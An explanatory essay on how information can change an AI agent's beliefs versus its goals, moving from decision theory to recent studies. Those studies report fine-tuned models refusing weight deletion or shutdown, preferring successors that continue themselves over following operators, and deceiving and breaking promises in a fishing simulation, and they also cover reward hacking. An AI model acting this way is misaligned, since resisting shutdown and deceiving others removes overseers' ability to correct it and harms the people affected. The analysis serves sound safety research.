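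Jeffrey conditioning covers the bad line. The agent divides the possibilities into cases Aᵢ that exclude one another, here fish and meat, and gives each a new probability. Every other belief B then follows:

P_new(B) = Σ P_old(B|Aᵢ) P_new(Aᵢ).

If the call leaves the program 80 per cent sure of fish, white is worth 8.6 and red 5. In Bradley's classification, this model allows an agent's information and prior beliefs to change, but its fundamental desires stay fixed. The values 10, 3, 4 and 9 stay constant, so the model can't explain a change in any of them.

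Classical and Jeffrey conditioning also assume that the agent's beliefs conditional on fish, or on meat, stay the same. Bradley accepts that this can fail when the manner of learning has an effect of its own. For example, discovering a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it may alter someone's other attitudes for reasons other than the evidence the snake's presence provides. The bereaved partygoer's letter had an effect of this kind. Both models describe only the effects that information has as evidence, so they cannot describe changes it causes in other ways.

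Generalised conditioning lets fundamental desires change too. Suppose the program reads a wine column, and the value it gives to white wine with meat rises from 3 to 12 while all its beliefs stay the same. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives the formula for such a case. The new desirability of an option X is

V_new(X) = V(X) + Σ P(Aᵢ|X) (V_new(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)),

where the cases Aᵢ are now the four combinations of wine and food. White gains 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 and rises to 11.2, while red stays at 7. The program buys white, just as it did after the telephone call.

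Grüne-Yanoff reports Bradley's result that generalised conditioning, with a suitable division into cases, can describe a change from any set of beliefs and desires to any other. An observer who fits it to a machine therefore learns nothing about whether the machine's goal changed. The model also doesn't explain why a number changed from 3 to 12.

It can also leave open what else should change. In Grüne-Yanoff's example, a diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She could put Chinese first and keep the rest of her order, move Afghan to the bottom, or reverse the whole list. The model permits all three. Grüne-Yanoff argues that she should change no more than she has to. If that means reversing as few comparisons as possible, it rules out reversing the whole list, which reverses three. The other two orders reverse two each,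 so the rule doesn't decide between them.

### Preferences that nothing learned could change

One could try to settle the matter by definition. Binmore defends what he calls Aesop's principle, that an agent's preferences, beliefs and assessment of what is feasible should be independent of one another. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, objects that most preferences ought to depend on beliefs. For example, people who hear that a restaurant's fish is not fresh should want to eat elsewhere. The principle can apply only to intrinsic preferences, which on Binmore's standard are those that nothing we could learn would change, though something other than learning, such as a blow to the head, might. Restricted to these preferences, the principle is more or less true by definition, and the important question is whether anybody has them.

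Bradley sees no reason to think so. People want to be wealthy, attractive and healthy, but not if these advantages would make others envious enough to kill them.

Strohmaier and Messerli think Bradley could mean two things in this passage. They accept the first, that people prefer different things in different circumstances, because fundamental preferences, on their account, need not survive every discovery. They reject the second, that every preference already rests on further preferences and beliefs, because the chain has to stop somewhere. Bradley's example seems to support only the first claim. Someone who gave up wealth to avoid being murdered might still want wealth for its own sake but want to stay alive more.

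Binmore's standard would leave nothing to test for in a machine. But Strohmaier and Messerli point out that even people who deny that fundamental preferences exist can ask whether a change entered the network of attitudes through a belief or a desire. The tests below rely only on this distinction.

### Taking the information back

Suppose the shopping program reads an email from the host and switches from red wine to white. Its owner wants to know whether it now expects fish to be served or values white wine more than it did before.

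The owner can retract the information and see whether the old preference returns. Bradley shows that generalised conditioning is reversible as long as no case has dropped to a probability of zero, so an agent that changes its mind about the evidence can undo the updates based on it. If the host writes again to say that the email was about a different dinner, the chance of fish should go back to 0.4, and a program with unchanged values should go back to preferring red.

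A program that keeps buying white wine after being told that the host will serve meat may not have changed its goal. It may doubt the correction. If it had become completely certain that the host would serve fish, it has ruled out every possibility in which the host serves meat, and ordinary conditioning cannot restore them. It may also have another reason for buying white. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a citizen who prefers democracy both for its own sake and because it helps to fight corruption. This citizen would still prefer democracy after being convinced that it doesn't help to fight corruption.

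The test can mislead in the other direction too. If the bereaved partygoer learned that the letter was a mistake, relief might make them want company again, even though the letter had never been a reason to think worse of parties. A retraction is also information, and it can cause a change in preference as easily as the original message can.

With software, the owner can make a cleaner comparison by running two copies. One reads the email and the correction, and the other reads neither. If the copies still choose differently, the messages have had a lasting effect, though it may be on the program's beliefs rather than its goals.

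### Stating the facts outright

The owner can also hold the program's beliefs constant by telling it the relevant facts and then asking it to choose. Before the email, the program would have chosen red if told that dinner was certainly meat. If it chooses white after the email when told the same thing, its expectations about the menu cannot explain the change. This test follows Bradley's reasoning that what an agent prefers on the supposition that something is true should not depend on how strongly the agent believes it.

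The result depends on which facts the owner states. In the weather example, telling both programs that it will certainly rain would not distinguish them, because each would take whichever bet paid more in the rain. Telling them that the chance of rain is one half would. If a bet on rain pays 10 coins and a bet on dry weather pays 20, a program that values all coins equally compares 5 with 10 and bets on dry weather. A program that values rainy-day coins three times as much compares 15 with 10 and bets on rain.

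The test's main weakness is that nobody can state every relevant fact. Bradley warns that an agent's preferences under a supposition can shift because its beliefs about what else would be true have changed. For example, if the host wrote that any meat would be cold chicken, the program might sensibly choose white wine for a meat dinner without valuing any combination of food and wine differently.

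The program must also accept what it is told. If it is already sure that dinner is fish, then when told to "suppose dinner is meat" it has to imagine something contrary to what it believes, and it may revise other beliefs to fit, such as who the host is. Bradley gives the example of supposing that it rained yesterday, which might require him to give up his belief that he went for a walk in the park.

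### Looking beyond the subject of the news

If an email about fish also changes which coffee the program orders, that suggests the email did more than supply evidence about dinner, because it seems irrelevant to coffee. But a fact can be relevant indirectly. Bradley describes a hay fever sufferer who hopes that a friend will serve lunch indoors. When he learns that the pollen count is low, he hopes to eat outside instead. Pollen doesn't affect where the friend serves lunch, and an observer who didn't know about the hay fever would be unable to explain why his hope changed.

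A single new fact can also cause broad changes in behavior. If the program learned that its owner had lost her job, it might reasonably change every order it placed. And a change of goal can be narrow. The wine column made the program value one combination of food and drink more highly, but the program's other purchases would have looked normal.

Sometimes a change in one preference spreads to another because the agent's preferences are linked for no good reason. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine someone whose preference for studying mathematics over sociology depends on a preference for David Bowie over the Bee Gees, though no belief connects the two. News that put this person off Bowie could change their choice of degree. An observer would be right that the news gave no reason to change degrees, but wrong to infer that the person had lost a fundamental preference for mathematics, because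 that preference was never fundamental.

Another test is to move the agent to a new setting, for example by having the program shop for another household whose menu it doesn't know. If it now favours white wine there and did not before, the change probably carried over from the first household. But the change could be one of belief, since the program may have concluded that people in this town tend to serve fish. A change that disappears in the new setting may still have been a change of goal, because Strohmaier and Messerli allow fundamental preferences to differ between situations. If a language model keeps both its goal and the news in its context, starting a new conversation removes both.

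### Looking inside the machine

Behavioural tests would matter less if researchers could inspect an agent's beliefs and preferences separately. If a program stores its four wine values in a table, its owner can read the table before and after the email. In a trained neural network, researchers have to find out whether anything corresponds to that table.

Researchers often use a probe, a small model trained to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between pairs of described outcomes and calculated the utilities that best fitted the choices. They then trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the internal activity, to predict those utilities. The predictions were more accurate for larger language models.

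This method measures whether a network carries information about how it ranks outcomes, but not whether it stores that ranking separately from its beliefs. The utility of "a bottle of white wine" depends on what food the model predicts will be served with it, so a probe trained on such outcomes would pick up derived preferences along with fundamental ones. To apply the method to the host's email, a researcher would need one probe for the probability that dinner is fish and another for the value of fully described dinners, such as white wine with meat. If the email changed only the probability, that would be evidence of a changed belief.

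Even then, a probe may find a quantity that the network represents but does not use when it chooses. The researcher could check by altering the activity the probe reads and seeing whether the program buys a different bottle. If this also changed the probability the program assigned to fish, the probe would not have isolated a preference.

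## Trained networks that store goals and knowledge together

A trained neural network has no separate place for its goal, unlike a shopping program that stores its wine values in a table. The network is a long chain of simple calculations, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the chain affects the next. A language model uses the same billions of weights to name the capital of Norway and to decide whether to help someone forge an invoice. Nobody marked some weights as knowledge and others as goals, and training doesn't require them to divide that way.

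Training a model on a sentence means changing its weights so that it gives the sentence a higher probability. Write θ for the weights, L for the loss (a number that is higher the less probable the model finds the sentence) and η for the size of the adjustment. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and one step of training replaces θ with θ − η∇L. Now let R be some tendency of the model, such as its probability of refusing to be switched off. The same step changes R by approximately

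−η ∇R · ∇L,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results. The change is zero if no weight affects both the sentence and the refusal, or if the effects cancel out.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. A training sentence becomes more probable as a + b increases, and the model's tendency to refuse is 2a − b. A training step that adds 0.1 to each weight makes the sentence more probable and also raises the tendency to refuse by 0.1, whatever the sentence is about. Learning can't have this side effect in an agent with a fixed utility function. In a real network, the side effect of any one sentence may be tiny, and only experiments can show how large it gets.

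A reinforcement learner that plans with a learned world model has the same weakness. Such an agent typically turns each camera image into a short code, predicts how its actions will change the code, and estimates from the code how much reward will follow. Suppose a warehouse robot encodes a stacked crate as (1, 0) and estimates reward as five times the first number plus the second, which gives 5. It then watches hours of video without rewards and learns to predict better, which changes its code for a stacked crate to (0.4, 0.9). The same formula now gives 2.9. If the estimated reward for sweeping is still 4, the robot will sweep, though it saw no evidence that stacking earns less reward. Training on further rewards would correct the estimate, but watching more video might not.

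### Telling a model what "I" refers to

A language model's "I" could refer to several things, and which one it refers to affects what would end the model. For example, restarting the program would end a model that is its running process, but not a model that is its weights. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether teaching a model one of five self-conceptions changes what it refuses. In these, "I" refers to the model's weights, its running process (which they call the instance), its family of past and future versions, its goal, or its stable preferences.

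Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions about what "I" refers to, what counts as the same self, what that self can survive and what ends it. One language model paraphrased each question 11 times. Another answered all 1,200 questions from the definition of each of five self-conceptions, producing 6,000 dialogues. The first model then checked that none of the dialogues stated or implied a preference, intention or value judgement. Hao and Ho gave five finished open-weight models further training, called fine-tuning, on these dialogues. They made five variants of each model, one for each self-conception.

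These dialogues contain more than information. They give the model sample answers to imitate, and "you are your weights" is closer to a definition than to a statement of fact. But no dialogue shows a model refusing or approving anything, so if the model's refusals change, it did not copy that change from an example.

In the main scenario, the model checks records for a company, and the operator asks it to approve a change. One version of the change would replace the model's weights and delete every copy of the old ones. Others would restart its process, retire its family of models, or replace its goal or its preferences. Hao and Ho report that variants refused to end the thing they identified with more often than the base models, which lacked the extra training. Refusals rose by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences.

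The rates in their own appendix do not support those figures. Averaged over the five models, the percentages of refusals are:

| What the change would end | Base models | Variants that identify with it | The other four kinds of variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53 | 71 | 24 |
| Running process | 29 | 62 | 7 |
| Family | 39 | 82 | 58 |
| Goal | 69 | 69 | 62 |
| Preferences | 97 | 91 | 67 |

Compared with the base models, refusals rose by 18, 32 and 43 points for the first three, stayed level for the goal, and fell by 6 points for preferences. The published figures are much closer to the gaps between the last two columns. One model, gpt-oss, distorts the comparison because its base version usually declined to answer, giving a decision about its weights in only 9 of 64 responses. Without it, refusals rise by about 16 points for the goal and stay level for preferences, where the other base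 models already refused almost every time.

Hao and Ho count 72 of 75 comparisons as matching their predictions. In this scenario, a variant refused more often than the average of the other four variants of the same model in 22 of 25 cases. Comparisons with the base models showed some large exceptions. The base version of Gemma refused every restart, but after learning that it was its running process, it refused only 22 per cent.

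The variants also became more willing to lose things outside their own self-conception, with average refusal rates falling in 14 of 20 comparisons. The family variants refused to have their weights deleted 5 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the base models, and refused to have their preferences replaced 41 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent.

In a second scenario, the operator is setting up another deployment while the first keeps running, and the model chooses which three of six components to carry over. The weights variants put the exact weights first in 90 per cent of responses, compared with 5 per cent for the base models. The goal variants put the current goal first in 77 per cent, compared with 59 per cent. The preference variants kept their preferences in the top three no more often than the base models did.

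### Copies and successors

All these self-conceptions except the running process allow a model to exist in several places at once. Hao and Ho asked each model whether an exact duplicate of it running elsewhere was the same individual. The share of yes answers was less than 1 per cent for the base models, 70 per cent for the weights variants, 39 per cent for family, 80 per cent for goal and 83 per cent for preferences. It was zero for the process variants, as their definition implies.

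The same pattern appeared in responses to a plan to shut the model down and give its work to the duplicate. The base models approved this plan in 47 per cent of responses, and the four variants that could have duplicates approved it in 74 to 95 per cent. When an unrelated model was to take over instead, those four approved in only 13 to 52 per cent of responses, and the base models in 58 per cent. The process variants mostly rejected both plans, since both would end the process.

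Hao and Ho then proposed making a copy that would do no useful work, while the original continued unchanged. The four variants approved in 42 to 53 per cent of responses, compared with 15 per cent for the base models. Nearly all of the base models' approval came from Gemma, whose approval rate fell from 69 per cent before training to 12 per cent or less after it. In the other four models, approval rose from 1.5 per cent to about 50 per cent or more. But the variants were also more willing to copy an unrelated model, which the base models never approved. Even the process variants approved copying themselves in 24 per cent of responses, though by their definition a copy would be someone else.

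The last scenarios put the model in charge of building its successor. It could train the successor to regard itself as the model's continuation, to put the model's instructions above the operator's, or to follow the operator. The base models chose a successor that follows the operator 96 per cent of the time. The family, goal and preference variants chose continuation in 43 to 48 per cent of responses, and the weights and process variants in about 10 per cent. Hao and Ho describe choosing continuation as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario's text contains no instruction to make the successor follow the operator, and it presents the configuration as the model's decision.

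Each variant also tended to pass on its own self-conception. When it could increase the share of one kind of identity description in its successor's training data, it chose its own kind in 67 to 88 per cent of responses. Hao and Ho also tested whether the variants favoured the belief itself or what it referred to, by offering choices that separated the two. The family, goal and preference variants almost always kept what the belief referred to, and hardly ever chose a successor that shared only the belief.

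Hao and Ho take this as evidence that these variants want to continue themselves. But the base models also kept their current preferences in 98 per cent of responses. When these variants of three of the models configured the successor of an unrelated system, they kept that system's family, goal or preferences about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for their own. Much of the effect may be a tendency to leave configurations unchanged.

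In all these results, models stated a choice from a short list of options in a single-message scenario. No model had access to its weights or tried to copy itself. Hao and Ho trained each variant only once, on a small set of dialogues built from templates, and did not test whether the effects survive further training.

### A new preference or an old reluctance

The refusals could mean that training gave the models a new fundamental preference, such as wanting their weights to survive as an end in itself. Or the models may already have been reluctant to be ended, and learned only that losing their weights would end them. In that case, the preference for keeping the weights comes from an old preference and a new belief, just as the preference for the winning lottery ticket came from learning that it had won.

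The base models' answers support the second reading. These models already refused over half the proposals to delete their weights or replace their goal, and nearly all the proposals to replace their preferences, so training had an existing reluctance to redirect. The second reading also explains why other refusals fell. A model that was protecting "me", and has learned that "me" is the whole family, has a reason to let one set of weights go. If training had only added a wish to preserve the family, the model would have had no reason to stop protecting its weights. The same reluctance also explains why the variants accept an exact duplicate as a replacement but reject an unrelated model.

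A reluctance to be ended does not explain all the results. The process variants refused more often than the base models to have their family retired (72 per cent compared with 39) and their goal replaced (85 per cent compared with 69), though by their own definition neither change would end them. Such a reluctance also gives no obvious reason to copy an unrelated model. It might give a model a reason to copy itself, as insurance against loss, but this would not apply to the process variants, whose definition of themselves excludes copies. Those variants also passed on their self-conception in 69 per cent of cases, though no successor could be another instance of the same running process.

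These remaining results don't point to one clear new goal either. Some may be effects of attention. A model that has just trained on 1,200 answers about weights may treat weights as important in any list, much as the cake eater in Dietrich and List's model started to care about health once it became salient. The second reading therefore seems to explain the refusals and replacements better, while the copying and the choice of training data look more like side effects of adjusting shared weights. In the terms used for the bereaved partygoer, the dialogues probably acted partly as evidence and partly as a cause.

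Researchers could distinguish the readings more clearly by first training a model until it had no reluctance about any kind of ending, and then teaching it that it is its weights. If the old reluctance explains why models protect their weights, this teaching should change very little. If the model started protecting its weights anyway, the preference would be new.

Hao and Ho also describe *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), in which Chua, Betley and colleagues trained models to claim to be conscious. The models then expressed a cluster of preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring. This result can be read in the same two ways. A model that already thought it wrong to end a conscious being would have a reason to object to its own shutdown once it considered itself conscious. But training a model to make a claim also trains it in what to say, so the study does not test information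 alone. A model might also have learned to talk like the conscious characters in its original training texts, who usually object to being deleted.

### Telling a model what people are like

Training a model on documents about other people comes closer to giving it information alone than training it on dialogues about itself. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one language model, Qwen3-32B, on invented news articles, research papers and policy briefs about people who use AI assistants. They made four sets of 12,358 documents from the same 1,625 situations, changing only the users' usual motive. In one set, for example, researchers use an assistant to review the literature because they want to make the findings accessible to colleagues and practitioners, for the public's benefit. In another, they use it to leave out contrary evidence and mislead their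 funders. The other two sets describe, respectively, users who pursue their own legitimate interests and users who just want to complete the task.

The training clearly changed beliefs. Each copy endorsed its own account of users, and a probe that Kumar and colleagues had fitted on unrelated true and false statements rated that account as more true than the others. The copies kept giving different estimates of users' motives even after receiving a message that their training documents were false. This makes it hard to test for a changed goal by retracting the information, because the belief persists too.

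Some of the new behaviour follows from the new belief. What Kumar and colleagues call the antisocial copy, which had read about exploitative users, attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the others. In a trust game, a model can send some of its $10 to another player, who receives triple that amount and may send some back. After seeing ten past exchanges in which the other player had returned very little, the antisocial copy sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. If it regarded people as exploiters and the device's returns as chance, it had a reason to treat them differently.

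Other results are harder to explain by a belief about users. When the record showed ten generous exchanges with a user of AI assistants, the antisocial copy and the one that had read about helpful users both expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10. But the antisocial copy sent $3.70 on average, and the other sent about $8.60. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo. Its antisocial version sent a stranger $1.10 and its other version sent $3.40, although the antisocial version expected slightly more in return.

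This comes close to holding an agent's beliefs constant and testing whether its choices still differ. Kumar and colleagues observe that forecasts and choices did not seem to change together. The evidence is not conclusive, because they asked for the expected return in a separate conversation, and two models that forecast the same average return may still assign different probabilities to losing everything.

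The antisocial copy also helped more with malicious requests, averaging 0.27 on a scale from refusal to direct help, compared with 0.03 for the original model. A model that had kept its aversion to harm and only become more suspicious should have helped less. The antisocial copy's preference for tasks that benefit the user over tasks that benefit a third party nearly disappeared, and it scored highest of the four copies on questions about manipulative and callous traits.

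Kumar and colleagues then put one antisocial copy in a simulated fishing community with four ordinary agents. Each agent's task was to maximise its own long-term income from fishing a shared lake. The lake held up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remained after each month's catch doubled, up to that limit, so five agents could each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. The antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, planned in private to mislead the others in every run, and broke its promises in 82 per cent of the months after it had made one. None of its 15 groups sustained the fishery for a year, whereas groups of five ordinary agents always did.

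The other agents took 10 tons each, and the antisocial agent went on taking more than they did. Taking its share early might have been rational if it had expected the others to plunder the lake, but their restraint gave it no reason to expect that. Its task was to maximise long-term income, so it also served its own goal badly.

The researchers tested several other explanations. They trained on a new set of documents, generated with instructions and filters that removed descriptions of how AI assistants behave, and the groups still collapsed every time. Training on stories about misbehaving AI systems produced a different pattern, in which 5 of 15 groups lasted the year. Training on sad or happy accounts of pure luck did not produce the suspicion. The effects therefore do not come only from copying bad assistants or from gloomy text.

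But the documents still describe people exploiting others in great detail, and training a model to predict text makes it better at producing similar text. The model may have learned both that users exploit people and how an exploitative person thinks. Learning the second is a kind of imitation, even though the documents are about humans, so it is uncertain how much of the change came from the factual claim. A stricter test would use documents that gave only the percentage of users with each motive, without describing what they did.

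### Documents that contain values or examples

Other researchers have deliberately used training documents to change a model's values. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one version of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a few thousand invented reports about animal welfare, and another on questions with compassionate answers. They tested both on 26 questions about situations such as farming and wildlife management, and scored the answers on criteria including whether they considered animals' interests and minimised harm. The version trained on reports scored 76.8 per cent and the other 40.4 per cent, though the first had also seen about 27 times as much relevant text.

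According to the reports, institutions that considered welfare got better results, and AI assistants with the usual training in good conduct come to empathise with other creatures of their own accord. These claims have the form of facts, and none of the reports included the statement "you should care about animals". If a model's goal were efficient farms, the first claim would give it a derived reason to recommend kinder methods. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh designed the reports to associate compassion with good outcomes by repeatedly mentioning the two together, and the second claim describes how an assistant like the model behaves. The reports therefore convey both values and an example to follow, so they do not count as information alone.

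The later part of the experiment is more informative about how networks store values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both versions on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 samples, the version trained on reports had dropped to 47.9 per cent and the other stood at 41.7. After 5,000, they scored 52.2 and 51.7, which was not a significant difference. The new samples contained no reason to care less about animals. A robot with a separate utility function could learn to write cover letters without its other goals changing, whereas this model's apparent compassion for animals weakened as it learned unrelated skills. In a separate experiment, however, the greater compassion towards people that the animal reports had also produced survived ordinary instruction training.

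Effects of this kind also occur when models are trained directly in conduct rather than given information in documents. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models by rewarding the answer in each pair that expressed a chosen value, such as empathy or curiosity. The models also came to express related, untargeted values, and sometimes contrasting ones, as one would expect if different values share weights.

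Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier, by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying what the training text said about AI. Each model then faced scenarios with two options, one of which was something like deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose that option 45 per cent of the time. When about 1 per cent of the training text was invented documents about AI systems behaving badly, the figure rose to 51 per cent. When the documents were about AI systems behaving well, it fell to 9 per cent. On other questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, it fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

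The difference remained after the models went through the usual later training in being helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34 per cent of the time, while the model that had read the good examples chose it 9 per cent of the time. Even the model that had read the bad examples throughout its training ended up better behaved than the ordinary one.

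The documents in this study show AI systems choosing an action and explain why they rejected the alternative. They are demonstrations, because a model that will later answer as an AI assistant can take them as samples of how to answer. In a purer part of the experiment, the researchers removed text instead of adding it. When they filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the documents, the rate fell from 45 to 31 per cent. Ordinary writing about AI therefore seems to affect how a model behaves, but that writing includes fiction, warnings and opinions as well as facts.

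A model can take on beliefs from training documents without acting on them. Jose and Stastny (2026) found such a case in *Shallow Beliefs*, a study of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this often start to behave badly in other ways, but not if a prompt during training says that the cheating is acceptable. Jose and Stastny put the same message into about 56,000 documents, which presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair flaws. After training on them, the model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged in a debate.

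The researchers then trained the model on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Afterwards, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. If the model had used its new belief as a premise, it should have concluded that it was doing nothing wrong, and its other conduct should have stayed the same.

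These documents also contain values, because they approve of a kind of conduct. But the result weakens the case for treating the refusals Hao and Ho report as derived preferences. To derive them, the models would have to combine the belief "I am my weights" with a reluctance to be ended, and a model that can state and defend a belief doesn't necessarily use it this way.

### Whether fine-tuning is learning

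One could object that none of these experiments shows an agent learning anything, because the researchers changed a finished model's weights until it gave different answers. On this view, fine-tuning edits the model directly, more like surgery than reading, so it is no surprise that it can change a goal. In Hao and Ho's case, the edit can even be removed. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights untouched and trains a small set of additional ones, so removing the additional weights restores the old model exactly.

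Some evidence supports this objection. An agent that learns from a report should give it more weight if the source is reliable. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that how strongly a model comes to believe an invented fact depends mostly on how consistent the training documents are and how directly they reinforce it, and much less on the apparent credibility of the people and institutions making the claim. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which models even adopted claims that their training documents marked as false. A person who believed such a claim after reading those documents would have misunderstood them, so training seems to affect a model through more than what the text gives it reason to believe.

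However, the content of the training text matters, as it did for the letter that put the partygoer off parties but not for the malformed file that corrupted a machine's memory. Hao and Ho's five sets of dialogues had the same format and number of questions, but what each variant protected depended largely on the content of its set. Kumar and colleagues matched their documents even more closely, and the models still behaved differently depending on the motive described.

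The objection also relies on a line between training and use. That line is clear for a model whose developers fix its weights before release, because nothing it reads afterward changes them. But an agent may keep learning after deployment by training regularly on its own records. For that agent, adjusting the weights is how it remembers what happened last month, and calling this surgery would imply that it never learns anything lasting. People's brains also change physically when they remember something they read.

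Suppose a warehouse robot of this kind trains every night on the day's reports, and some of them describe customers who claimed refunds for goods they had in fact received. The robot should become more suspicious of refund claims, which is a change of belief. If it responded as Kumar and colleagues' model did, it might also become less generous to honest customers and more willing to deceive its coworkers, though nobody had told it to change in either way or rewarded it for doing so.

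The reports could affect an agent even if they made up little of its training text. When documents about exploitative users made up only 1 per cent of the training text, Kumar and colleagues' model endorsed the documents' claims 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after training on ordinary web text alone. The effect on the model's behaviour was less regular and did not increase steadily with the number of documents. Kumar and colleagues also describe a longer-term feedback loop, in which accounts of failed cooperation between people and today's models become training text for later models and lead them to expect less of people.

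Such changes might not last. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, further training on a few thousand unrelated samples removed the advantage of the animal reports, and Jose and Stastny cite other work in which the effects of similar training often did not survive later stages of training. An agent that trained every night on varied material might lose an accidental change of goal within weeks, but it could lose an intended goal in the same way. A developer who wanted to preserve the goal would have to keep training the agent on it or test it after every update, whereas a fixed utility function stays the same without upkeep.

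## Goals that a language model carries in its context

Most agents built on language models take their task from their context, so a model can change what it pursues while its weights stay fixed. Suppose a company uses a model as a travel agent. The context starts with a message from the company, "Book trips for our staff", followed by an employee's request to get from Paris to Lyon. The model then searches the web, and the program running the model adds the results to the context. The model reads all of this as one sequence of words and word fragments, and predicts what comes next.

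Labels in the sequence mark which parts came from the company, the employee and the search tool. But the labels are also part of the text, and the model learned how to interpret them in training. Unlike the mining program, a language model has no rule that limits new information to changing its probabilities, so a fact on a web page might affect its estimate of the fare, its idea of the task, or both.

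### Inferring which task is in play

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, tried to explain how a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its context. Most documents keep to one subject and style, so a model that predicts documents well has to work out the underlying kind of document it is reading, which they called a latent concept. When the model later sees several worked examples of a task, it infers the concept they share and continues accordingly. The researchers built a small artificial dataset with this structure, and networks trained on it learned from examples in context.

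*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) gives the idea as a formula. If x is the context, y is the model's output and c is a possible concept, then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|c) p(c|x).

The formula uses a sum for simplicity, though the concepts may form a continuous range. Training determines how the model behaves under each concept, while the context determines how probable each concept is.

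For an agent, the concept might be a task or a character. Suppose the travel agent's context is consistent with two roles. The model gives a weight of 0.7 to being a purchasing clerk who wants low fares and 0.3 to being an assistant at an environmental charity who wants low emissions. The plane is cheaper, so the model favours the plane. While looking up the address of the Lyon office, it reads in the organisation's annual report that staff took half as many flights last year. If this sentence is six times as likely in the charity's documents as in those of the clerk's employer, the weights become 0.7 and 1.8, or 0.28 and 0.72 once scaled to sum to 1. The model now favours the train, although the report contained no instruction and the network's parameters did not change.

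The hospital robot's weights on speed and safety changed in the same way when the nurse spoke. But the robot's designers chose its candidate goals and its rule for reading evidence, whereas the travel agent got both from its training text, and nobody can list them. The robot was also estimating which goal was right, while a language model, according to Xie and colleagues, estimates what kind of text it is in. A long extract from a detective novel makes a detective's voice more probable, but it isn't evidence that the company wants the agent to sound like a detective.

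Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested how well this kind of inference predicts a model's behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, up to 128 examples of a character's answers to questions about what it would say. One character believed that life has no meaning. In their account, the evidence for a character c over the alternative c′ adds up on a logarithmic scale:

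log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)].

If the odds of the character start at 1 to 64 and each example doubles them, the character's probability is about 11 per cent after three examples, 50 per cent after six and 89 per cent after nine. Behaviour therefore changes slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. In the real model, later examples counted for less than earlier ones, but the curve had this shape. Predictions for results that Bigelow and colleagues had held back correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

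These examples demonstrated how to answer, so the experiment does not show that plain facts can switch a model's role. It does suggest that a model can switch characters quite suddenly, after text only slightly longer than text that had little effect.

### What reading did to political answers

The experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of information alone is in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, by Geng, Chen, Liu and colleagues. They define a model's stated belief as what it answers when asked what it believes, and its behaviour as the action it chooses when a task offers several. A belief shift is a change in either one after the model processes some context. The researchers measured only these outputs and did not examine the models' internal activity.

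The researchers asked models to support or oppose 51 policies, such as stricter gun control and a universal basic income. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a position, and had another model judge that position. Each model then read one of 14 political texts, cut off at 80,000 words, and summarised the parts that best captured its spirit. Seven texts were conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and seven were progressive, including Karl Marx's *Capital*. Afterwards, they asked the models the same questions again. In a separate "research" condition, the model searched the web for material about one of these texts and summarised that instead.

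The percentages of answers and actions that changed were:

| Model | Stated belief after reading | Stated belief after research | Behaviour after reading | Behaviour after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
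| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |

Reading a text moved the models' stated beliefs towards its politics. Conservative texts had more effect, probably because the models started out mostly progressive and had more answers to change in that direction. Grok 4 changed about 34 per cent of its stated answers after a conservative text and 20 per cent after a progressive one. The effect also varied a lot between individual texts. *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a policy programme, changed 51 per cent of Grok 4's answers, and Machiavelli's *The Prince* changed 16 per cent.

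These books argue and recommend as well as report facts, and a policy programme is mostly recommendation, so they are not strictly information alone. The request for a summary may also matter, because the model's own description of a book's spirit presumably stays in its context.

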